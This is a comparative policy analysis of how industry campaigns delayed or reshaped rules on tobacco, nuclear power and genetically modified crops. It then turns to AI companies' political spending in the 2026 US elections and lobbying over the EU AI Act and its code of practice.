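Norway was one of the quickest countries to regulate tobacco, but it still took nine years to get from an official report to a law. The Norwegian Board of Health reported on smoking in 1964, the same year as the US Surgeon General (Lund 2002, *What messages did the Norwegian tobacco industry communicate to consumers*). Parliament banned all tobacco advertising in March 1973, and the law extends the ban to pipes and cigarette paper (Norwegian Ministry of Health and Care Services, *Existing Tobacco Act and Tobacco Advertising Regulations*). It took effect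 in 1975, together with pack warnings and a minimum age of 16 (Norwegian Directorate of Health, *Tobacco Control in Norway*).

Finland passed its Tobacco Act in 1976 and ended tobacco advertising in 1978. For *Tobacco industry strategy to undermine tobacco control in Finland*, Hiilamo searched the tobacco companies' released files and found that the companies used the same methods there as in other industrial countries. They slowed the law but could not stop it. Hiilamo argues that they lost credibility by flatly denying the health risks, because health campaigners were active both in society and in parliament. The study focuses on the 1980s and early 1990s, so it explains the stricter law of 1995 better than the original ban.

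West Germany took much longer. After British doctors published an influential report on smoking in 1962, the health minister, Elisabeth Schwarzhaupt, asked an expert commission to review it. The commission accepted that smoking was harmful but said that statistics alone could not prove causation. It recommended an agreement with the industry on advertising and more research at the industry's own institute. A voluntary code on advertising to young people followed in 1966, and a ban on television and radio commercials in 1974. The government later sued to overturn an EU advertising law and adopted a wider ban only in late 2006, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Germany balks at EU smoking bans* reported.

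Historians have often blamed West Germany's late tobacco rules on the Nazis, whose campaigns against smoking may have discredited later campaigns. Elliot (2015), in *Inhaling Democracy*, gives more weight to the country's post-war free-market doctrine, under which restrictions on advertising looked like "economic authoritarianism". The health ministry was founded only in 1961, when cigarette makers, scientists and other ministries already had ties to one another. Two studies use industry documents to examine the companies' role: Kyriss (2008), in *Der Verband der Cigarettenindustrie*, concludes that the manufacturers' association delayed advertising rules, smoking bans and tax rises, and Gruning (2012) describes how the industry set the finance and trade ministries against the health ministry.

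These explanations are compatible, since a ministry that already dislikes restrictions is easy for companies to recruit. For the same reason, the documents cannot show how much of the delay the companies caused. Elliot also found that the West German industry accepted that smoking carried risks but played them down, and paid for research on a less harmful cigarette. This softer position seems to have worked better for it than denial did for the companies in Finland.

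Swiss voters rejected broad bans on tobacco advertising in 1979 and 1993, but in February 2022 about 57 percent approved a ban on tobacco advertising that reaches children. In *The tobacco industry's tactics to block prevention measures*, the Swiss anti-smoking group OxySuisse accuses the companies of delaying laws and then filling them with exceptions. It adds that they accept measures of little effect, such as age limits, in return for the removal of advertising bans. This account fits the aims in the companies' own files, but the 1979 and 1993 votes suggest that for decades most Swiss voters also sided with the industry.

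The United States is harder to place because whether a country counts as early depends on which rule one looks at. It took cigarette commercials off the air in 1971, before West Germany did, but it still allows much of the print advertising that Norway banned, partly because its constitution protects commercial speech.

Early rules were also not necessarily successful. In an answer to Parliament, a British minister used Norwegian figures to argue against an advertising ban (Hansard, 1983). From 1974 to 1982 the share of men who smoked fell by 13 percentage points in both countries, while the share of women who smoked rose by 2 points in Norway and fell by 8 in Britain. These raw figures are weak evidence of whether Norway's ban worked, since taxes and habits also differed between the two countries, but they are a reason not to treat the date of a law as a measure of public health.

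### Reactors and protest

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared the conflicts over nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. In the early years, very similar alliances of companies and officials backed the technology in all four countries, so differences in the industry's power cannot easily explain why the results diverged. Kitschelt looked instead at how easily new groups could bring their demands into politics and how well the state could carry out its decisions.

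| | State can carry out its policy | Others can obstruct its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open to new demands | Sweden | United States |
| Closed to new demands | France | West Germany |

In Sweden, the political parties took up the issue of nuclear power. A 1980 referendum narrowly favoured finishing the planned reactors, and all parties agreed to respect the result. In France, protesters could not influence policy through the courts, the parties or local councils, so the government built its reactors on schedule. West German protesters were also shut out of national policy, but they could use the courts and the state governments. After more than 50,000 people demonstrated in 1979 against a waste plant at Gorleben, the state's premier refused to go ahead with it. *The nuclear power controversy in western Europe*, by the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin in Resources, describes these cases.

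Kitschelt thought that scholars had overrated lawsuits, because no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. Lawsuits could still delay a builder by years. Kitschelt also rejected the idea that France pressed on with nuclear power because it lacked strong oil companies, since West Germany and Sweden also had weak energy industries and both retreated from nuclear power.

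Four countries are too few to test such a theory. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, extended the comparison to 18 and measured each movement's success up to 1986 as

reactors planned but stopped ÷ reactors originally intended

Across all 18 countries, the openness of the political system had no significant connection with this ratio. Opponents did best in Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which all had fairly closed systems. Four of these countries had never begun a nuclear programme, so their governments could give up their plans with little loss. When Kolb removed those four, openness mattered, as Kitschelt had argued. With or without them, disagreement among the political parties had the strongest connection with success, and the size of the protest movement had no significant connection.

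A weakness of Kolb's measure is that it counts reactors a country planned but never built, many of which utilities dropped for economic reasons, as they did in the United States.

Public opinion may be partly an effect of the differences between countries, as well as a cause. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) compared governments' plans with what they built and with polls. In the table, a positive lead means more people thought the risks of nuclear power unacceptable than thought it worthwhile.

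| Country | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Share in 1988 | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 68% | 70% | +2 | −3 |
| Belgium | 50% | 66% | +12 | +6 |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% | +11 | +19 |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 19% | −32 | +1 |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | +26 | +27 |
| Italy | 43% | 0% | −24 | +46 |
| Denmark | 23% | 0% | −3 | +49 |

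In 1978 opponents of nuclear power were ahead in public opinion in France and Belgium, where they went on to lose, and behind in Italy and Denmark, where they won. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that people came to accept nuclear programmes they could not stop, and took a cancelled programme as proof that nuclear power was a problem. This explanation is plausible for France but less convincing for Italy, where opinion turned after the Chernobyl accident, before the November 1987 referendum that led to the closure of the plants. Britain differs because its programme shrank mainly through the industry's own difficulties.

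Chernobyl also shows that an accident creates an opportunity for change, but someone in politics has to take it up. It is a rare natural experiment, because the fallout reached several countries within days. At Kehl, in West Germany, the authorities forbade children to play on the grass, while officials across the Rhine in Strasbourg said that lettuces very similar to Kehl's were harmless. Protest surged in West Germany, where a campaign against a reprocessing plant was already under way and the Social Democrats opposed the plant. The Dutch government, weeks from an election, postponed its decision on new reactors, which left protesters with nothing to oppose. In France every major party backed nuclear power, and little happened.

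### Modified crops

Sheila Jasanoff's book *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain, Germany and the EU. According to *Regulatory diversity*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, officials everywhere claimed scientific authority for whichever policy they preferred. *In the democracies of DNA* (2005), also by Jasanoff, summarizes the national differences. American agencies worked with existing laws and left the courts to handle complaints afterwards. Britain relied on expert bodies to judge each case. Germany preferred detailed legislation, such as a 2004 law that set up a register of genetically modified crops and made their growers pay for contaminating other farmers' fields.

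Jasanoff attributes these differences to stable political cultures, but such cultures explain the form of the rules better than their timing. British policy on crops began almost as permissively as American policy and tightened after the "mad cow" scandal of 1996. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel describes a larger reversal. From the 1960s to the 1980s, American rules on health and environmental risks were generally stricter than Europe's, but since about 1990 Europe's have often been stricter. Vogel attributes the change to public pressure, the preferences of the officials in power, and the standards by which governments judge risk, all of which can shift within a decade.

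Jasanoff's own material contains a better test of public trust. While Britons were turning against genetically modified food, they accepted research on human embryos up to 14 days old, which the US government declined to fund except on existing cell lines. A licensing authority created in 1990 supervised the embryo research and kept the public's confidence, which the agriculture ministry's experts had lost after concealing their doubts about the safety of beef. Britain's political culture was the same in both cases, so the regulators' reputation probably explains much of the difference, although the two technologies also raised different worries.

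Martin Bauer's *Atoms, Bytes and Genes* (2015), which compares nuclear power, computing and biotechnology, likens public resistance to pain because it can warn developers to change course. On this view, a campaign that only quiets objections can harm the industry that pays for it, as the "safety myth" harmed Japan's nuclear industry.

### Who needs the government to act

Kolb scored political systems by features such as federalism, a second chamber of parliament, referendums and strong courts. West Germany, Switzerland and the United States were among the most open. Their institutions helped opponents block many reactors, but also helped companies stop tobacco laws, and none of the three adopted a full ban on cigarette advertising for decades. Norway and Finland, which had more closed systems, acted early.

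Blocking points, the stages at which somebody can stop a decision, favour whoever benefits if nothing happens. They help tobacco companies, because cigarettes stay on sale until a government restricts them, and opponents of nuclear power, because a reactor cannot open without a licence. With genetically modified crops, they helped opponents in Europe, where governments had to vote on each new crop, and companies in the United States, where no new law was needed.

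With this in mind, six conditions seem to matter:

- A visible, sudden harm puts a rule on the agenda. Smoking kills slowly and one person at a time.
- An independent scientific body can settle a dispute over the hazard, provided that the industry has no hand in its work.
- Many blocking points protect an industry that only needs to keep things as they are, and hurt one that needs approval.
- Organised opponents can turn a concern into a demand that politicians must answer.
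- A state united behind an industry can outlast hostile opinion, and a divided one gives opponents allies.
- People discount reassurance from companies and officials who have misled them before.

The table applies them to the main cases. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Visible, quick harm | Independent scientific authority | Blocking points favour | Organised opponents | State support for industry | Trust in the industry's side | Result of the campaign |
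|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, tobacco (1964–75) | No | Yes | Neither | Some | Weak | Unclear | Failure |
| Finland, tobacco (1976–95) | No | Yes | Neither | Strong | Weak | Low | Some delay, then failure |
| West Germany, tobacco (1962–2006) | No | Partly | Industry | Weak | Strong in economic ministries | Mixed | Long delay and reshaping |
| United States, tobacco (1964–71) | No | Yes | Industry | Weak at first | Strong in Congress | Falling | Reshaping, preemption, some delay |
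| France, nuclear (1973–88) | Yes, played down | No | Neither | Strong, then weak | United | Low | Programme built as planned |
| West Germany, nuclear (1975–88) | Yes | Partly | Opponents | Strong | Divided | Low | Partial failure |
| United States, nuclear (1971–88) | Yes | Partly | Opponents | Strong | Divided | Falling | Failure, with tighter rules |
| United States, crops (1986–2000) | No | Yes, and it mostly agreed with the companies | Industry | Weak at first | Strong | Fairly high | Light rules from the start |
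| EU, crops (1998–2004) | No | Damaged by the beef scandal | Opponents | Strong | Divided | Low | Failure |

Industry campaigns are most likely to delay rules when the harm develops slowly, the industry can carry on if the government does nothing, and part of the government takes its side. They tend to reshape rules when science or public demand makes some rule hard to avoid but the people who write it are friendly to the industry, as with the US warning law of 1965 and the West German advertising code. Campaigns usually fail when an industry needs permission from a divided state, and an accident makes failure more likely.

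### Cases that fit badly

Although the American nuclear industry had money, a sympathetic agency and allies in Congress, the rules it faced kept getting stricter. This largely fits the pattern, because every plant needed a licence, opponents could intervene in the licensing, and the regulator could tighten its requirements without a new law. But the industry also needed Congress to keep renewing the limit on accident liability, and Congress did, so an industry seeking approval can apparently get it when few voters are paying attention.

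A government can act early when opponents have few points at which to block a law, but it also needs a reason to act. Britain had few such points, and a respected report by its doctors set out the science as early as 1962, yet it relied largely on voluntary codes until a 2002 law banned most tobacco advertising. Elliot cites the historian Virginia Berridge, who points to cooperation between the industry and the government in the 1950s and to the lack of a strong anti-smoking lobby until the early 1970s. Denmark, which makes its own cigars and pipe tobacco, also moved slowly, and *Towards Tobacco-Free Generation* attributes this largely to the industry's influence.

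Governments sometimes regulate industries they are involved in. Italy banned tobacco advertising in 1962, when the state had a monopoly on making cigarettes. A monopoly has little need to advertise, and a ban makes it harder for foreign brands to win its customers.

Trust does not easily explain the French case. After the Three Mile Island accident, more than three-quarters of French people polled thought that a similar accident could happen in France and that the public would not learn the truth about it. Yet 45 percent wanted to continue the nuclear programme and 37 percent did not. Distrust weakens a campaign only where people have some way to act on it. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* similarly concludes that neither critical opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy.

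### How far to trust the pattern

Six conditions that are either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only nine cases, so many different explanations would fit it equally well. Kolb's larger sample is not much more reliable, since removing four countries was enough to make the openness of political systems appear to matter.

In Kolb's data, the countries that had not yet built reactors were also smaller, had more opponents of nuclear power and had more divided parties, so statistical analysis cannot separate the effects of these conditions. Divisions among politicians also influence public opinion, and hostile public opinion in turn divides politicians.

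Countries can rank differently depending on which forecast their nuclear construction is compared with. Belgium, France and Finland built far more nuclear capacity than a 1974 forecast had predicted, but roughly what forecasts from 1977 and 1982 predicted, because governments had expanded their plans after the oil crisis. The later forecasts, however, can hide the protesters' success, because planners in some countries, such as Switzerland, had already allowed for it.

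Countries also influence one another. West German officials and cigarette makers both cited foreign rules, and Germany's final advertising ban came from EU law, so its date is weak evidence about domestic politics.

The most serious problem is that anyone who fills in such a table knows how each case ended, and may call a state divided because the industry lost there or united because it won. A fairer test would rate the conditions before the outcome is known. Europe's decision in June 2026 to loosen its rules for gene-edited plants shows why this matters. Rated in 1998, the same conditions would have pointed to strict rules, and only someone who noticed how far scientific advice and governments' positions had since moved could have predicted the change.

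## AI industry messages, spending and the 2026 US elections

Unlike the tobacco, nuclear and crop disputes, the American dispute over AI rules has no known outcome yet. Since August 2025, AI companies, their executives and their investors have paid for advertisements and election campaigns while Congress and the states were still deciding what to require. More of the money has come from people who favour light national regulation, but Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has helped to pay for a rival campaign for tighter rules.

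### The main messages

In its launch announcement, Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" (Georgia CEO, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025). Whether that complaint is fair depends on the policy. Changing requirements added years to the construction of some nuclear plants, but a duty to report accidents would place little burden on an AI developer.

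In the same announcement, the network opposed policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, said in May 2026 that the candidates it supports would pass a national framework that "wins the race against China", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Competition with China also appears in advertisements that don't mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, mentioned only his support for technology investment to "defeat China". The argument has some force against rules that would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, but much less against rules on how American employers or hospitals use AI, which would apply to Chinese products too.

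The network's most specific complaint is about state laws. When it launched, Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt, accused their opponents of trying to "erect a patchwork of regulation" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A year later, a spokesman said it was very difficult to protect people and encourage innovation state by state "in piecemeal fashion" (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Food companies made the same argument to Congress against Vermont's label.

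The fourth message is about jobs. Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, have become unpopular, and Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, defends them. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes its argument that driving investment away "will cost Americans good-paying jobs". Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) summarises a fuller case by the investor Gavin Baker, who wrote that data centres employ electricians, plumbers and welders, and make up more than half of the local property tax base in Quincy, Washington. Much of that employment is in construction, though, and ends when the centres are built. Some towns have also given the tax revenue away. In Hillsboro, Oregon, opponents are suing the city over tax breaks that in some cases last 25 years, according to OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states*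 (2026).

Public First, the rival network, answers the patchwork argument by opposing federal efforts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who helps lead it, says the question is whether there will be "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created". His statement is also advocacy, and it praises the technology while calling for limits on it. The two networks are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Both support some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted. They disagree mainly about what states should be allowed to do.

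### Who paid

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry built for the 2024 elections. Like Fairshake, it raises a large fund, supports friendly candidates in both parties and attacks unfriendly ones. Its two arms are Think Big, for Democrats, and American Mission, for Republicans. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a venture capital firm with large AI investments, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025. OpenAI was not among the supporters that the network named at its launch.

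Build American AI is a dark money group. When it launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the group planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. Like the nuclear industry's Committee for Energy Awareness, it has a name that does not reveal who funds it, but the leaders of Leading the Future have openly spoken for it.

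At the end of August 2026 the nonprofit had about $50 million and began a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It planned advertising, research and local organising, and announced another super PAC, Building the Future. It also praised the approach of the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, who had required data centres to pay their own infrastructure costs and paused new grid approvals until an audit. By endorsing these terms, the group was trying to influence the content of rules rather than prevent them.

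Meta has concentrated on state elections. Super PACs it funds were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates, including in California, Illinois and Texas, according to reporting that Jenkins cites. Meta and Google also created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for that state's legislative races.

Public First consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs, one for each party and one for both. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads it with Stewart. The nonprofit said it had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then and gave another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026). Public First Action does not publish its donor list, but Carson told CNBC that it includes employees of OpenAI and Google.

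Anthropic prohibited the use of either donation to influence the election of a candidate. This condition matters less than it might seem, because money reserved for public education can free other donations for elections, and "public education" about AI policy is itself a persuasion campaign. Anthropic's support for tighter rules does not show that the rules would benefit the public, just as Philip Morris's support for the 2009 tobacco law did not show that the law would. The company has explained its reasons, including the danger of AI systems escaping human control, but it also sells AI and competes with the firms whose investors fund the other side.

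| Group | What it wants | Known backers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Light regulation under one national rulebook | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, the AI company Perplexity | More than $140 million raised by April 2026 |
| Build American AI | The same, and more data centres | Does not have to disclose donors | About $50 million in hand, August 2026 |
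| State-level super PACs | State candidates friendly to AI | Meta, and Google in California Leads | $65 million planned by Meta's groups; $10 million for California Leads |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | Stronger safeguards, with states free to act until federal ones exist | Anthropic ($40 million), its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million), others undisclosed | $80 million raised by June 2026 |
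| Guardrails Alliance | Tougher rules than Leading the Future accepts | Current and former OpenAI employees, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner | At least $0.9 million spent |

The $140 million figure comes from the network itself, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The rows overlap and mix money raised with money planned, so they cannot be added up. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that favours limits on political money, estimates in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI donors on both sides gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms.

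Some campaign spending is hard to trace even where the law requires disclosure. Leading the Future paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. The Campaign Legal Center complained in May that this hid the consultants and advertising firms that did the work. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The Federal Election Commission has too few members in office to decide the matter. When food companies hid their donors in Washington State's labelling campaign, the penalty came years after the vote, and in this case there may be no penalty.

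### The Bores primary

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to the Intercept investigation *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Of this, $21.3 million was spent supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Bores lost the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan in June.

Bores lost even though most of the AI money in the race supported him. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First's Democratic super PAC spent $13 million for him, and with other groups the total on his side came to nearly $19 million, according to Jenkins. (Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million.)

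The winner, Micah Lasher, had also sponsored the New York law, and went further than Bores by supporting a halt to new data centres. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, suggested in an article that Encode AI reposted that Lasher could be worse for the industry than Bores. Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

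Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores has also said that the spending drew more attention to AI as an issue. The attacks brought him publicity, but $19 million of spending in his favor would also help a little-known candidate, and one race is not enough to separate the two effects.

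Defeating Bores may have been secondary to influencing other candidates. Molly White, a writer who tracks the technology industry's political spending, thought one new member of Congress would make little difference to AI rules, and that the super PACs were chiefly "sending a message to other candidates" who might take a side, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). A candidate who quietly drops the subject of AI leaves no record, so this kind of influence is hard to detect, for the reason Dür gave about Brussels.

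There is some evidence that the warning did not work on everyone. In the same week as Bores's defeat, Doug Fiefia won a Republican state Senate contest in Utah. He had refused the White House's request to drop an AI transparency bill and had made the industry's money a theme of his campaign. In Florida, both sides seem to have courted Byron Donalds, the leading Republican candidate for governor, rather than threatening him. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support him, while Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to a federal override of state AI laws.

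Industry money had already produced mixed results. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries in March. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on Gober's advertisement, and he won his nomination.

### The November results

The networks spent relatively little after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had $34 million in the bank but had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Public First had spent $1.1 million.

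Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a critic of corporate political spending, told The Intercept that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Public First's spokesman said that Leading the Future's biggest backers were walking away. Neither speaker is neutral, and there are more ordinary explanations. Field experiments suggest that advertising changes few votes in general elections, so a sensible donor might stop giving at that stage anyway, or save the money to lobby the next Congress.

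The $250 million total given in many reports of the results covers both cryptocurrency and AI spending. Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of it, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan reported from White's tracker. Meta and others also spent money on state races, which is excluded from these figures.

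The distinction changes how bad the results look. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that, by the day after the vote, the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far, after the industries had spent $74.7 million on it. About $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race, which the Democrat Sherrod Brown won against Jon Husted. The AI groups lost much smaller sums, as the table shows. The table's figures are White's, except those in the first row.

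| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million (White) or $4.8 million (Stan) for Darline Graham, Republican, mostly from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican, from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican, from the same group | Lost |
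| Alabama, 2nd House district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary, from Public First | Lost in November |
| North Carolina, 1st House district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in the general election, from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th House district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican, from Public First | Evans lost |
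| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in the primary, from Public First | Won |

Annie Andrews, Graham's opponent, called Graham "Data Center Darline". Public First described the night as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reported. But Public First had backed losing Republicans too, and the table offers little evidence that either network's position on AI decided any race. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

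The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network presented its own results more favourably, saying it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy because the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

### What the public thinks of AI

When Anthropic (2026) announced its first donation to Public First Action, it cited polling in which 69 percent of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The company was campaigning for regulation and chose a favourable figure, but the figure is consistent with other polls. In a May 2025 survey, more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy, which is at odds with the argument against a patchwork of state laws. The Gallup survey from that spring also found strong support for safety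 rules.

These answers show a general preference, and campaigns had hardly begun to argue against it. Support could fall once advertisers attack a particular law, as with food labels.

Opposition to data centres has been growing. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in August 2026, 61 percent of adults opposed a new data centre in their community, up 12 points since March. Among Republicans, 54 percent were opposed. In a Gallup poll that the Campaign Legal Center cites, 70 percent opposed AI data centres in their area. Most people's worries are practical, such as electricity costs, which concerned 77 percent of respondents in a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

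Polls on data centres are weak evidence of what the public thinks about the laws that Leading the Future and Public First are fighting over, because people can oppose a building nearby without wanting safety tests for AI models. People object to motorways and prisons near their homes while accepting that the country needs some. Politicians may still treat opposition to data centres as support for AI regulation.

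The industry's advertising for data centres had little time to work, since Build American AI announced its campaign nine weeks before the election. On election day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. That doesn't prove the advertisements failed, because such votes take place where opponents are already organised, and opinion had been moving against the industry for months, as it had against Monsanto in Britain before its 1998 advertisements. An earlier industry campaign in Oregon and six other states also met opposition. While it was running, Hillsboro's city council voted unanimously for a 120-day pause on approvals.

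President Trump may have made it harder for the campaign to persuade people. On the day it began, he wrote that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor", which drew complaints from his own supporters. American officials made much the same mistake when they disparaged European worries about genetically modified crops.

### Why the results say little about the messages

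The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the large technology companies, had catalogued more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs by August 2026. Most of them did not discuss AI, according to Jenkins. An advertisement that calls a candidate a "MAGA warrior" may help him win, but his win would not show what voters think of AI rules. Advertisers usually talk about whatever they expect to work, so the super PACs may have expected other topics to win more votes than AI.

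Staying silent also protected the sponsors. In a Data for Progress poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had helped. Guardrails Alliance paid for the poll, and people often don't do what they say they would, but the finding fits the experiments on front groups.

Winning records are also poor evidence that spending changes votes, because donors favor likely winners. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in safe seats, so it could have expected a high success rate without changing a vote. A donor who supports a certain winner may still gain a grateful legislator, which is a reason to spend but is different from persuading the public.

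Losing records in 2026 are also misleading because Democrats had a strong year and won control of both houses of Congress. They took Republican Senate seats in states including Maine, Iowa, Texas and Kansas, where AI groups had spent just $81,000. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, but the national swing would have defeated many of them even without any AI spending.

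Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives more credit to voters' anger over data centres, which he thinks helped Democrats win. The strongest evidence for this is Ohio, where Brown made data centres a main theme and won. The national evidence is weaker. According to MPR News, NPR counted more than $45 million of advertisements mentioning data centres from January to August, but the two parties' candidates spent nearly equal amounts on them and mostly made the same complaints, so neither party gained an obvious advantage. AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026), which counts broadcast advertisements by their main subjects, found only $7.6 million spent on data centres by August. That was 0.25 percent of the spending sorted by issue, and the topic ranked 43rd of 78.

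The results may still influence AI policy if legislators blame data centres for Husted's defeat, whether or not he would have lost to the national swing without them. Before the vote, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned the technology industry that his defeat would make politicians across the country wary of data centres.

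## Whether industry pressure delayed or changed AI laws

Legislators wrote most of today's AI laws before the 2026 elections, so that year's campaign spending cannot explain them. The laws' successive drafts are better evidence of company influence. Four disputes left enough of a record to compare what companies asked for with what lawmakers then changed: those over the EU's AI Act, two California bills, New York's RAISE Act, and federal attempts to override state laws.

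### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI mainly according to its use. It requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the rules for these models became the most disputed part of the law.

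OpenAI told EU officials in a 2022 paper, which TIME published the next year, that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a text that would have required the makers of all such models, whatever their size, to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Two weeks later more than 150 executives, from companies including Renault and Airbus, warned in an open letter that this text would damage Europe's competitiveness. In November, France, Germany and Italy said they wanted only codes of conduct for these models, with no penalties at first. Two AI developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had also been pressing for lighter rules. Mistral's advisers and shareholders included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites him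 as a case of the revolving door between government and industry.

The deal of December 2023 rejected pure self-regulation but narrowed the duties the Parliament had proposed. Makers of general-purpose models must generally document them, summarise the training data publicly and have a copyright policy. Only makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a threshold few models had passed at the time.

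Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described industry attempts to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its computing threshold. Companies partly succeeded on the exemption, which frees open-source models from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. They had less success with the threshold, which is a tenth of the one President Biden set in October 2023 for reporting to the US government.

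Whether industry weakened the EU's AI Act depends on which draft the final law is compared with. Its duties on general-purpose models are lighter than those the Parliament wanted but stricter than the 2021 proposal, which had none. The French and German governments also wanted home-grown rivals to the American developers, and might have resisted the Parliament's text even without lobbying. Companies also disagreed with one another. An association of small European digital firms favoured duties on model makers, because the burden would otherwise fall on businesses that build products on their models. Company pressure probably helped reshape the law during the 2023 negotiations, but it caused no clear delay, and the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025.

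The Act left the details to a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a simple way to show that it complies. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and about a thousand people took part, including company staff. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory would have to examine. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination was on a list of risks for companies to consider. The final code requires all signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

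Birhane and colleagues, citing other critics, say that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights were optional. The change over discrimination fits that claim, and the large developers had complained throughout that the drafts went beyond the Act. But several of the experts who led the safety work were researchers worried mainly about catastrophes, and they had their own reasons to concentrate on dangers specific to the most powerful models. It remains unclear whether companies reshaped the code. Meta refused to sign even the final version. The code appeared in July 2025, ten weeks late, but the legal duties still began on the original date.

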